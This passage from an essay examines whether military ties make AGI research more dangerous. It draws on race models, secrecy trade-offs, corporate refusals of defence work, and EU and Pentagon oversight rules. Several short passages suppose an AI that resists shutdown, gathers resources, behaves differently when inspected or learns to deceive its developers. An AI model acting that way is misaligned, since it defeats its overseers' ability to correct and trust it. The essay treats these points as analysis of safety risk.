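IIIM is less strict with civilian institutions that have some military income. Under what it calls a 5-15 rule, it will not work with an institution if military funds paid for 15% or more of its projects over the past five years. A department that ran 40 projects in those five years could have had five with military money (12.5%) but not six (15%). Robohub's *Icelandic research institute unveils ethical robotics policy* (2015) described a stricter rule that would exclude any organisation with even partial military funding in the past five years.

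The rule counts projects rather than money, so a department could pass with one large weapons contract and 39 small civilian grants. IIIM defines military funding as money "explicitly intended for furthering a military agenda". Under that definition, it is unclear whether an Office of Naval Research (ONR) grant to study memory counts, because the Navy may not have a use in mind for the work. If such grants count, many leading American computer science departments would probably fail the test, because so much of their research money comes from the Pentagon.

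Thórisson gave his reasons in the newsletter announcing the policy (IIIM, 2015). He worried about what people would do with AI, particularly in secret, and did not take seriously the idea of a machine that acquires free will and decides to enslave people. During the Cold War, governments recruited hundreds of thousands of citizens to spy on their neighbours. He thought a few PCs with AI software could soon do the same job, and that with AGI one person might do more than an army of spies. The institute's board added that military funding had pushed AI research towards hostile uses and could contribute to an arms race.

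Thórisson was therefore as concerned about surveillance as about weapons. Yet Iceland Review (2015) reported that IIIM was developing mobile software for Icelandic police officers on patrol. This was consistent with the policy if the software did not invade anyone's privacy. In effect, IIIM objects to military money because of its source but decides whether to take on police work according to its purpose.

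The policy gave IIIM a clear reason to turn down military work, and the institute probably lost little income by doing so. Iceland has no standing army, and a public research fund had given IIIM 400 million krónur ($3.1 million). But American defence agencies pay for research abroad, so IIIM was giving up a possible source of income.

The policy did less to persuade others. A few weeks after its release, Thórisson told Iceland Review that people who had already thought about the issue were very positive, but that he had heard little from anyone else. IIIM updated the text in April 2025 without changing the main rules. IIIM's *A Civilian A.I. Policy* describes the policy as probably the first of its kind and suggests that it "may still hold a unique place in the world". If so, hardly anyone has followed the institute's example in ten years.

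### Europe's civil-only rule

The Human Brain Project, the survey's other project without military ties, was civilian as a condition of much of its funding, whereas IIIM chose to be. It ran from 2013 to 2023 and brought together about 500 scientists and engineers to study and simulate the brain. The EU supplied roughly €400 million, much of it through the Horizon 2020 programme. Article 19 of the programme's regulation required all funded work to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The Mansfield Amendment had done roughly the reverse, limiting the Pentagon to research with a military purpose.

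Applicants completed an ethics self-assessment, which became part of the grant agreement and which the European Commission could audit. Ulnicane (2020) explains in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU* that the Commission's guidance still allowed military partners to take part. It also allowed projects to develop technology that met both military and civilian needs, provided the research itself clearly focused on civilian uses. An army laboratory could, for instance, have joined a project on navigation for hospital robots. The rule therefore did not forbid the kind of collaboration that the survey counted as a military tie.

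The rule did affect which goals researchers were paid to pursue. In the United States, DARPA helped fund the comparable BRAIN Initiative and openly wanted neurotechnology for military use. A European team could not have used Horizon 2020 money for that purpose.

Members of the Human Brain Project's ethics team thought that a rule about aims was not enough. In *The Limits of Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, they pointed out that regulating intentions can hardly prevent hostile uses of research that began with good intentions. Aicardi, Bitsch and colleagues followed in December 2018 with the team's formal advice to the project, *Opinion on 'Responsible Dual Use'*. They proposed looking for harmful uses in politics, security and intelligence as well as in war, and treating research as "of concern" if the researchers had paid no responsible attention to such uses.

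This describes the problem better than the civil-only rule does, because a police force can misuse a brain scanner as badly as an army can. But it is much harder to enforce. An auditor can check whether a grant proposal mentions weapons, but reasonable people will disagree about what counts as responsible attention.

The team recommended that the project consider conditions for working with institutions that take military money, and that the EU set up an advisory body to oversee all EU-funded research with military, intelligence, security or political potential. The project's governing bodies approved the opinion and created a working group to carry it out. Ulnicane, who co-chaired the group, describes its workshops, lectures and webinars but gives no example of research that the group stopped.

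### Code that anyone can download

According to Research Professional News, the ethics team also thought that open science makes it difficult to manage the use of brain research responsibly. Published code is perhaps the clearest example because a military can use it, like an open-weight model, without contacting the people who wrote it.

Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, describe the same trade-off in robotics. Openness makes results easier to reproduce and speeds up development, but it also helps states and other groups that want robots for military use. The same trade-off now applies to AERA, because anyone can download its code from GitHub. Fitzgerald and colleagues had recorded the code as closed in 2020.

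Some researchers have tried to prevent military use of their software through licences. Thórisson and Brent Britton wrote the CADIA Clause, which anyone can add to a software licence to prohibit military and unethical uses. The licences in Jaeger and Geiger's *Civil Software Licenses* go further. They forbid using the software to develop any weapon, and forbid any use by institutions legally authorised to use weapons, which would seem to include many police forces.

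A licence that bans military use could deter a defence contractor that fears being sued. It is unlikely to stop a foreign army or a classified project, because the programmer may never find out. Meta's ban on military use of Llama did not stop researchers at People's Liberation Army institutes from adapting it. Such bans also conflict with the standard definition of open-source software, which does not allow restrictions on the field of use, so other programmers may be reluctant to build on the code.

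### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles and other objects in drone video automatically. Google joined as a subcontractor that year. When the work became widely known in early 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was meant for non-offensive uses.

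In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the following year. Pichai then published AI principles under which Google would not develop weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance that violated international norms. Google would continue to work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. It is debatable whether these principles would have ruled out Maven. Labelling a truck in a video does not itself injure anyone, but a commander may use the label to choose a target.

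The employees were well placed to protest. AI engineers could easily find other jobs, and Maven was reportedly worth only about $9 million to Google at first, although managers hoped for far more later. That October Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required certifications.

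Maven continued without Google. Palantir took over a large part of the work, and by 2026 the Pentagon was using Maven to help find thousands of targets in Iran. No public evidence shows that Google's departure caused a long delay. The protest may have had some influence on the Pentagon's rules, because the consultation that led to them began the same year. The department adopted these ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and one principle requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

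Google gradually returned to defence work. In December 2022 it won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, with a ceiling of $9 billion. In February 2025 it deleted its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but it doesn't name any use that it will refuse. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini had become the first model on GenAI.mil.

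### OpenAI drops its ban

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. OpenAI then rewrote the policy, removing those words but keeping a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said some national-security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA to protect open-source software from attack.

That example was defensive, and few people would object to it. But in December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on defences against drones. In June 2025, only 17 months after dropping its general ban on military use, OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon.

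OpenAI could easily remove its old ban because it was only a company policy, which OpenAI could rewrite without outside approval. The EU's civil-only rule is in legislation, and changing it requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. That makes the rule more durable, but it could still change. In January 2024 the Commission opened a consultation that included the option of dropping the exclusive civilian focus in parts of its next research programme.

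### Employees try again

In 2025 about 300 DeepMind employees in London reportedly sought to join a union, partly because of Google's change of principles and its business with the Israeli government. Microsoft employees protested for months about the Israeli military's use of the company's cloud services. That September, after The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, the company cut off some of the unit's access to storage and AI services.

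Microsoft could do this because the services ran on its own computers. It could not have recalled a model that the unit had already installed. The unit had reportedly begun moving its data elsewhere, so the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

In February 2026, while Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's terms, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse the same two uses. This was a sensible response to what had happened with Maven. The Pentagon can replace one supplier that refuses, but would have much more trouble if all the leading companies held to the same limits.

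OpenAI soon made its own deal with the Pentagon, and Google reportedly followed, so the companies did not form a united front. After criticism from employees and the public, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans, so the pressure seems to have improved the terms. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

### Is refusal worth it?

Refusal works best as a way to avoid complicity. Somebody who thinks it is wrong to help build a weapon doesn't have to show that refusing will stop it from being built, just as a doctor can refuse to take part in an execution that will happen anyway. IIIM's researchers and the engineers who left Google could all act on this reason. The reason is less useful to people who publish their code, because they may contribute to a weapon without having the chance to refuse.

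The cases give little support to the claim that refusing military money keeps research open. In the 2020 survey, ACT-R had open-source code and ONR funding, while AERA had neither. ONR was paying for basic research, which the government generally lets researchers publish. Secrecy becomes a greater problem when researchers adapt a system for a particular military user, so refusing that work could do more to protect openness.

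Refusal has also done little to establish a norm. Google's principles attracted far more attention than IIIM's policy, but Google abandoned the part restricting military work once that work became more attractive and its competitors were doing it. A norm that depends on one company's goodwill is unlikely to survive when it conflicts with the company's commercial interests.

Maven is good evidence for the objection that if one group refuses military work, others will do it. The Pentagon could replace Google because several companies could build software to recognise trucks, though replacing a supplier can take time and money, and the military may get a worse product. The objection is weaker when the refuser has something rare. Nobody had to replace IIIM, because no military is known to have asked for AERA.

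The evidence is mixed on whether companies influence the military more by supplying it or by leaving. Anthropic's contract limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude, but the company lost that influence when it refused to drop its last two conditions. Google may have influenced the Pentagon's principles by leaving. A supplier probably has the most influence when it is willing to leave and hard to replace, and keeps that influence only while both are true.

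Three ethicists at the University of Basel argued against banning military neurotechnology because a ban could delay treatments for civilians and drive military experiments underground, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Dual-use technology*. A single laboratory's refusal would have little of either effect, but a widely followed norm of refusal might have both.

Democracies need defence, which is a serious objection to every good researcher refusing military work. Iceland belongs to NATO and relies on its allies' armed forces, so IIIM can follow a principle that not every country could adopt. But a democracy can defend itself without the help of every laboratory, and part of what it defends is people's freedom to decline such work. The objection is also much weaker against refusing only particular uses, since a country may need AI to detect incoming missiles but not to track its own citizens.

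## Do military ties make AGI research more dangerous?

Many people who refuse military work believe that it makes AI more dangerous. The developers of AGI might lose control of it, or whoever controls it might use it against other people. Critics can argue that military ties feed a race between states, bring secrecy, put destructive aims into general systems, or bring AGI sooner. The strength of these arguments depends on the kind of tie. A Navy grant for research on memory, for example, is very unlikely to start an arms race.

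### A race that one state could win outright

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, compared advanced AI with nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better successors, which design better ones still, too fast for people to supervise. Some writers wanted regulation to slow this down, and others replied that competition between countries would defeat any such attempt. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison. Applied to military ties, the argument has four steps:

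1. A state that began an intelligence explosion a few months before its rivals might end up many generations of technology ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm them safely.
2. States that distrust each other will therefore hurry to be first.
3. Hurrying leaves less time for safety, and an accident could kill people everywhere.
4. Military ties make states more likely to join the race, or to run harder.

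Ordinary military AI does not have the effect in step 1, because a country with slightly worse drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But leads of several years do occur. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and British scientists worked on it openly. Step 3 is a collective action problem, because the winner would keep most of the benefits while everyone would share the risk of an accident. The governments least worried about accidents would also tend to take the lead.

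Step 4 is the weakest. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that at least two dozen countries had national AI plans by mid-2019. Many wanted AI for defence, but a country can plan to use AI without planning to build AGI. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found no military openly pursuing AGI for strategic purposes. Of the nine AGI projects with a Chinese lead or partner, six also involved the United States, which looks more like cooperation than a race. Companies can also race each other for customers without military involvement.

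A race between governments could still be worse than one between companies, because it could make war between great powers more likely, as EA Forum's *AI race* points out. There has also been some official interest since 2020. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a congressional commission that in 2024 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was advice and not an actual programme, but it could still influence officials in Beijing.

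### How rivalry reduces safety in a simple model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ* with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

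Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because a laboratory can know exactly what staff and computers it has without knowing how hard AGI is to build. Suppose every team has chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has now added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams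 stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{ne}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With *μ* = 1 and two teams that regard each other's success as a disaster (*e* = 1), *s* is 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50%. Reducing enmity to 0.6 raises *s* to 0.83 and cuts the probability to about 17%. With three teams at full enmity, the probability is about 67%.

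A military tie would most obviously raise enmity, *e*. Engineers at two rival companies may have worked together and might not mind much which company wins, but two armed forces would usually mind a great deal which side wins. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, treats competition over AGI as an existential contest rather than an ordinary arms race, and an officer who agreed would have an enmity close to 1.

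Military involvement could raise or lower the number of teams. A secret state project would add one, while a national project that absorbed several companies would reduce the total. The parameter *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. It depends mainly on the technology, although a funding agency could favour methods that offer little reward for cutting corners. At *μ* = 2, even two completely hostile teams would take full precautions.

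These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure enmity or *μ*. The model also gives every team the same enmity and the same range of capability, so it does not describe a huge military laboratory competing with a few start-ups. It counts any AI that avoids disaster as a success, even if the winner uses it to conquer everyone else. It also leaves out regulators, as readers pointed out in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong. The discussion also includes the point that developers may need some kinds of safety to make a system work at all. This should matter to an army, because a weapon that might attack its own side is of little use to it.

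### Does secrecy help or hurt?

Armed forces classify much of their work, so fewer outsiders can look for faults in it, which could make accidents more likely. Foreign governments also have to guess how advanced the work is. If they assume the worst, they may speed up their own projects, making a race more likely.

Most publicly known military ties did not bring this kind of secrecy. In the 2020 survey, 11 of the 15 projects based wholly or partly at universities published at least some of their code, compared with 14 of 39 at private companies. Projects seem to have kept their code closed more often because of commercial competition than because of military funding. Classified work does bring secrecy, but only the closer military ties involve it.

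It is also less obvious than it seems that rivals should know about each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues solved their model for three levels of knowledge. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
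| Two teams, *e* = 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but a military that kept its project secret would still know its own capability. So the relevant comparison is between teams that know every team's capability and teams that know only their own. Secrecy makes no difference here at full enmity, but raises the risk from 48% to 58% at an enmity of 0.6. If *μ* is 2 and two teams are fully hostile, however, secrecy lowers the risk from about 42% to 33%.

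Military secrecy can make AGI research more or less dangerous because it changes which teams take risks. When everything is public, the leading team cuts its precautions if the second-place team is close behind. When each team knows only about itself, teams with low capability take large risks, but they seldom win when skill matters a lot.

Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to reach agreements. Their model also doesn't include outside researchers, who might spot faults the developers have missed. Losing that outside scrutiny seems the better reason to worry about secrecy, and it applies to classified projects rather than to published research with a Navy grant.

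### Teaching a general system to do harm

A navy might pay developers to train a general system to deceive enemy commanders and choose targets. This training might then affect how the system behaves in other settings, and a general system could be used almost anywhere, including in banks. On this argument, a military purpose is more dangerous in AGI than in a single-purpose weapon such as a torpedo.

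This argument is more convincing for some technologies than for others. TacAir-Soar's knowledge of air combat was in rules that people had written for that purpose, so someone who downloads Soar for a factory does not get those rules with it. A neural network does not neatly separate what it learned for one task from what it learned for another, so the worry is more serious for today's models. But the companies that supply these models to the Pentagon also sell them, or closely related models, to civilians, and have commercial reasons not to make them aggressive.

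A system may be dangerous even without a destructive aim. Shulman and Armstrong cite an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that many goals are easier to achieve with more resources and better protection from attack. An AI that schedules deliveries could therefore have a reason to acquire computers and prevent people from switching it off. It might behave well during tests, while it is weak, and cause great harm once it has more power. If this is right, removing the military aims from AGI would leave much of the danger.

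But military use can make the same fault more harmful. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, objected to a US "Manhattan Project" for AGI partly because an uncontrollable system might end up running national security systems. A faulty model can do more damage in charge of missiles than in a hospital's billing office. This is a good reason for caution about weapons or command use, the fourth rung of the ladder of military connection, but not much of a reason to oppose a basic-research grant.

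### Would military money bring AGI sooner?

If defence money speeds up progress towards AGI, and safety research does not speed up as much, there will be less time to make AGI safe. DARPA paid for most US AI research for decades, which gives some historical support to the claim that defence money speeds up progress.

In 2009, though, AGI researchers doubted that large sums would make much difference. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and 17 of the 21 were doing AI research. When asked how an extra $100 billion a year would affect the arrival of human-level AI, they moved their expected dates by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, although a typing error meant that some of them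 considered $1 billion instead.

Many of the experts thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. Several expected a large increase in funding to slow the field down, because scholars would turn to administration and making money. They were probably sincere, since they stood to gain from the funding.

They were probably also wrong about the importance of money, since the strongest general-purpose models now come from companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. But very little of that money comes from the Pentagon, which is a separate problem for the argument. Military funding may still matter to a university laboratory, but it is no longer likely to determine when AGI arrives.

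### An army, a company or an open-source project

Goertzel and colleagues also asked the same 21 people to imagine that the first AGI able to pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation well enough to seem human, came from the US military, a private company or an open-source project. For each case, the respondents estimated the probability that the result would be strongly negative for humanity.

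The experts' opinions varied widely. Four put the probability above 60% no matter who built the AGI. Only four gave the same estimate in all three cases, so most experts thought the developer mattered, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that the experts were especially divided over military and open-source projects.

One reason may be that some of them were more afraid of the AGI itself and others of the people controlling it. Someone worried about misuse could reasonably fear an open-source AGI because any criminal could run it, or a military AGI because one government would control it.

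The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), also reports strong disagreement on other matters, such as when AI would reach various milestones. The sample was small, and people who attend an AGI conference are likely to be unusually optimistic about building it soon. The respondents were also not experts on armed forces. The assessment is decent evidence that AGI researchers in 2009 had no consensus that military development was worse, but weak evidence about whether it is.

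### Safety work at the projects with military ties

The 2020 survey allows a more direct check because it recorded how much attention each project paid to AGI safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed a project as "active" if it made dedicated safety efforts and "moderate" if it acknowledged the issue without such efforts. They classed the rest as "dismissive", or as "unspecified" if there was too little information. If we count both active and moderate projects as engaged with safety, 30 of the 72 were engaged.

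| Project with military ties | Host | Engagement with AGI safety |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | University | Unspecified |
| China Brain Project | Government academy | Unspecified |
| CLARION | University | Unspecified |
| Cyc | Company | Active |
| Leabra | University | Moderate |
| LIDA | University | Not engaged |
| RCBII | Government academy | Not engaged |
| Sigma | University | Unclear from the survey's totals |
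| Soar | University and company | Not engaged |

The survey's totals imply that it classed LIDA, RCBII and Soar as either dismissive of safety or unspecified. The totals don't show whether Sigma was engaged with safety. So two or three of the nine projects with military ties were engaged (22% or 33%), compared with about 44% or 43% of the other 63.

That difference could come from the projects' academic setting rather than their military ties. Most of the tied projects are academic, and Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a group of mainly academic projects that pursue AGI for the sake of knowledge and pay little attention to safety. But the academic setting explains less than this suggests, because 5 of the 13 purely academic projects (38%) were engaged with safety, compared with 19 of the 42 purely corporate ones (45%).

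Comparing academic projects only with each other is fairer, but the numbers are so small that one project, Sigma, determines whether military money seems to matter. If Sigma was engaged, the rate was two in five for projects with military ties and three in eight for the rest, which is almost the same. If Sigma was not engaged, the rates were one in five and four in eight.

We can also compare just the 11 projects whose stated goals were purely intellectual. Of the six with military ties, only Leabra was engaged with safety, compared with three of the five without such ties. The projects with military ties were less often engaged with safety, but a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in five. On these figures, academic setting is not clearly a better explanation than military money, and neither explanation is well supported.

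The survey's classifications are also rough. It classified Cyc as "active" because the website of its commercial partner, Lucid, said that the software gives reasons for and against each conclusion. That helps an analyst, but it falls well short of a plan for controlling AGI. By contrast, the researchers behind AERA, which refuses military money, had written about how to keep an AGI safe while it improves itself. In 2017 the survey had classified Leabra as "unspecified" because it missed a relevant paper. A project can also do safety work without publishing it, and a program that models how students learn algebra may need little safety work.

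### The case for military caution

Military ties could also reduce the danger. Armed forces have guarded nuclear weapons for decades, and they are used to vetting staff, restricting access and testing equipment before relying on it. If AGI is as hazardous as its critics fear, it may be safer with an organisation that has this experience than with a company trying to beat its competitors to market.

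The argument is strongest on theft. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the think tank RAND found that companies may be unable to protect a model's weights from a determined state without government help. Theft raises the risk of accidents as well as misuse, because a thief could run the model without its developers' precautions.

However, keeping spies out does not make the model behave well. Unlike a nuclear warhead, the kind of AI that Omohundro described might act differently when an inspector is watching. Skills learned from handling nuclear weapons may therefore not transfer to AI.

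The Manhattan Project is a useful example of how carefully a military programme treats a small chance of an enormous disaster. Its scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and they went ahead after informal calculations suggested that this was extremely unlikely. A formal analysis confirmed the result in 1946, after the first bombs had exploded. As Shulman and Armstrong argue, this is little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a serious risk. Nobody had to make that choice, because the scientists had concluded that the risk was tiny.

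The military's record with AI software is not especially reassuring either, because there is little published evidence of how often IDA, FRESH or the time-saving tools on GenAI.mil made mistakes. Armed forces presumably test missiles more thoroughly than office software, but they may adopt a general-purpose model as office software and later use it for more dangerous work.

Most military ties would not bring the benefits of military caution. A psychologist with a grant from the Office of Naval Research does not get armed guards or a test range. A laboratory would need much closer ties to get them, and close ties are also the most likely to bring secrecy and provoke foreign rivals.

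### "Unilateral disarmament"

In September 2026 the race argument became a practical dispute. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on developers to increase their AI models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported calls to slow down. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI until safeguards were in place.

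The Pentagon responded the same day, hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due to arrive in the United States. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital intelligence officer, accepted that the technology had risks but said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk. He said American companies were ahead of China and would stay ahead, and that the Pentagon wanted to use their commercial dominance.

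The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this answer. Suppose two teams are fully hostile and *μ* = 1. If both race, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of success if it wins, so the race is worth 0.25 to each. If one drops out, the other has no reason to hurry and can build its AI safely. But the team that dropped out regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster, so it gets 0. Because racing is worth more than dropping out, a government that sees its rival this way will not stop alone.

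If both teams instead agree to take full precautions, each still has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner is certain to succeed. The agreement is worth 0.5 to each, twice as much as the race. "Unilateral disarmament" is therefore a good objection to stopping alone but not to slowing down together. Sanders had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause, which would not be unilateral, although his bill alone could not bind China. And if the United States really is ahead, it can probably give up some of its lead to improve safety.

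Stanley's remarks also support step 4 of the race argument better than anything in the 2020 survey. Stanley, a senior defence official, cited rivalry with China as a reason not to slow down, and his department had come to depend more on the companies concerned. He said only about 80,000 people in the Pentagon had used AI before GenAI.mil, far fewer than use the platform now. But Trump also opposed restrictions on AI, so the policy might have been the same if the Pentagon had bought no AI.

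A joint slowdown would be hard to arrange. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, conspicuous plants, but Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor the people and the computers very closely, and a state that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish.

Newer analyses disagree about what to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states halt dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit. It also discusses whether the main danger is the race itself or the period before AGI, when governments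 may not know how close a rival is to building it.

If that uncertainty is dangerous, close military ties make it worse. Inspectors might be able to visit a commercial data centre under an agreement, but few governments would let foreigners into a classified laboratory.

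## What military ties change about oversight

Foreign inspectors would join universities, regulators, auditors and legislators in overseeing AI projects. How much each of these existing overseers can see depends on how close a system has come to military use.

Suppose a psychologist uses a grant from the Office of Naval Research (ONR) to build a computer model of how people divide their attention. A former student turns it into a commercial assistant that sorts alarms for hospital staff, and the Navy later buys the assistant for its sonar rooms. The rules that govern the software change along the way, even if the code stays nearly the same.

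### In the laboratory

NSDD-189, a directive that President Reagan signed in 1985, protects researchers' freedom to publish. Its policy is that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research includes both basic and applied work whose results scientists would ordinarily publish. If national security requires secrecy, officials are supposed to classify the research. They may not put milder restrictions on unclassified work unless a statute allows it.

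The directive covers secrecy and doesn't make anyone responsible for judging whether building the model is wise. The psychologist's university has a review board to protect the volunteers in her experiments, but under federal rules the board should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

Export controls on fundamental research are also light. The Commerce Department's rules for dual-use exports do not cover software or technology that comes from such research and is "intended to be published". This exemption matters even if nothing leaves the country, because showing controlled technology to a foreign doctoral student counts as exporting it to the student's country. Navy funding does not remove the exemption unless the contract lets the Navy veto a researcher's papers, because the researcher would then no longer be free to publish.

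### On the market

Once the student's company keeps its code secret, the research exemption no longer covers new work. The company can still export most ordinary software without a licence, but not to sanctioned buyers, and it may need permission to sell to some military users in countries such as China. These controls generally don't cover published software, so a company that releases a model for anyone to download needs few licences.

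In Europe, the hospital assistant would come under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI products. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" causes most of the difficulty, because some systems have both military and civilian uses. One of the Act's explanatory recitals deals with these cases.

| What happens to the assistant | Does the AI Act apply? |
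|---|---|
| Researchers develop it in a laboratory | No, unless they test it in real-world conditions |
| A company sells it to hospitals | Yes |
| A company builds a version only for navies | No |
| A company sells the same version to hospitals and navies | Yes for the company, but not for the navies' military use |
| A navy lends its version to the police | Yes, for the police use |

The EU AI Act's military exclusion is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a single-purpose tool such as software that sorts alarms. A company might sell a chatbot to the public in France and supply the same underlying model to the French navy. The exclusion, in Article 2(3), covers AI "systems", meaning finished products such as the chatbot, but does not mention the general-purpose "models" inside them. The Act sets separate duties for developers of these models. All must document their models,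 and those with the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The company could not escape these duties by signing a contract with the navy.

The developer could, however, train a special version for the navy alone, much as Anthropic made Claude Gov for national-security customers. The finished system and the navy's use of it would probably fall outside the Act. Regulators might then know a good deal about the civilian model but nothing about a military version that refuses fewer requests.

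European regulators can't see a military model's later training or its military use, but they can still ask about the base model it shares with the civilian version. That makes the gap in oversight smaller than it first looks, because if a model learns to deceive its developers, it may well learn this while they train the base.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention excludes defence outright: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The organisation's 1949 statute had already placed defence outside its remit. The exemption for national security is narrower. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights. Lawyers could argue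 over whether a navy chatbot that answered sailors' complaints about housing would count as national defence or ordinary administration.

Armies must still obey the law under both exclusions, and commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever software they use. But the laws of war were written for conduct in war, and they do not require anyone to test a general-purpose model before 3 million people start using it for office work. The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so American companies face less civilian regulation even without a military exclusion.

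### In the Navy

When the Navy installs the assistant, the Pentagon's own rules apply. The best known is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before developers formally start work on it and again before a unit receives it, but the directive does not ban any weapon.

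The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by a person. It requires no senior review if the assistant only tells a sonar operator which contact to look at first, or if the operator chooses a submarine and a homing torpedo follows it. If the Navy let the assistant choose the submarine and launch the torpedo, the directive would normally require both reviews. Some defensive weapons that a person supervises, such as those that protect a ship from a barrage of missiles, are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in an urgent case.

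General-purpose AI mostly enters military work in ways the directive does not cover. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and requires no senior review of a program that recommends targets to an officer who then decides. However, Congress has made the directive harder to weaken unnoticed by requiring the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

The Pentagon's main guidance for AI other than autonomous weapons is the set of ethical principles it adopted in 2020. GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), an audit published on 14 October, describes how officials added six "tenets" in 2021 and a plan with 64 lines of work in 2022. The principles and tenets are still official policy. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*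 (2026) that the tenets are only a memo, "not a department instruction".

In January 2026 the Pentagon's new AI strategy redefined "responsible AI" to include using models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military work. A company's refusal to allow some uses therefore now counts against its model, even though an outsider might see that refusal as a safeguard.

### Three people for ten posts

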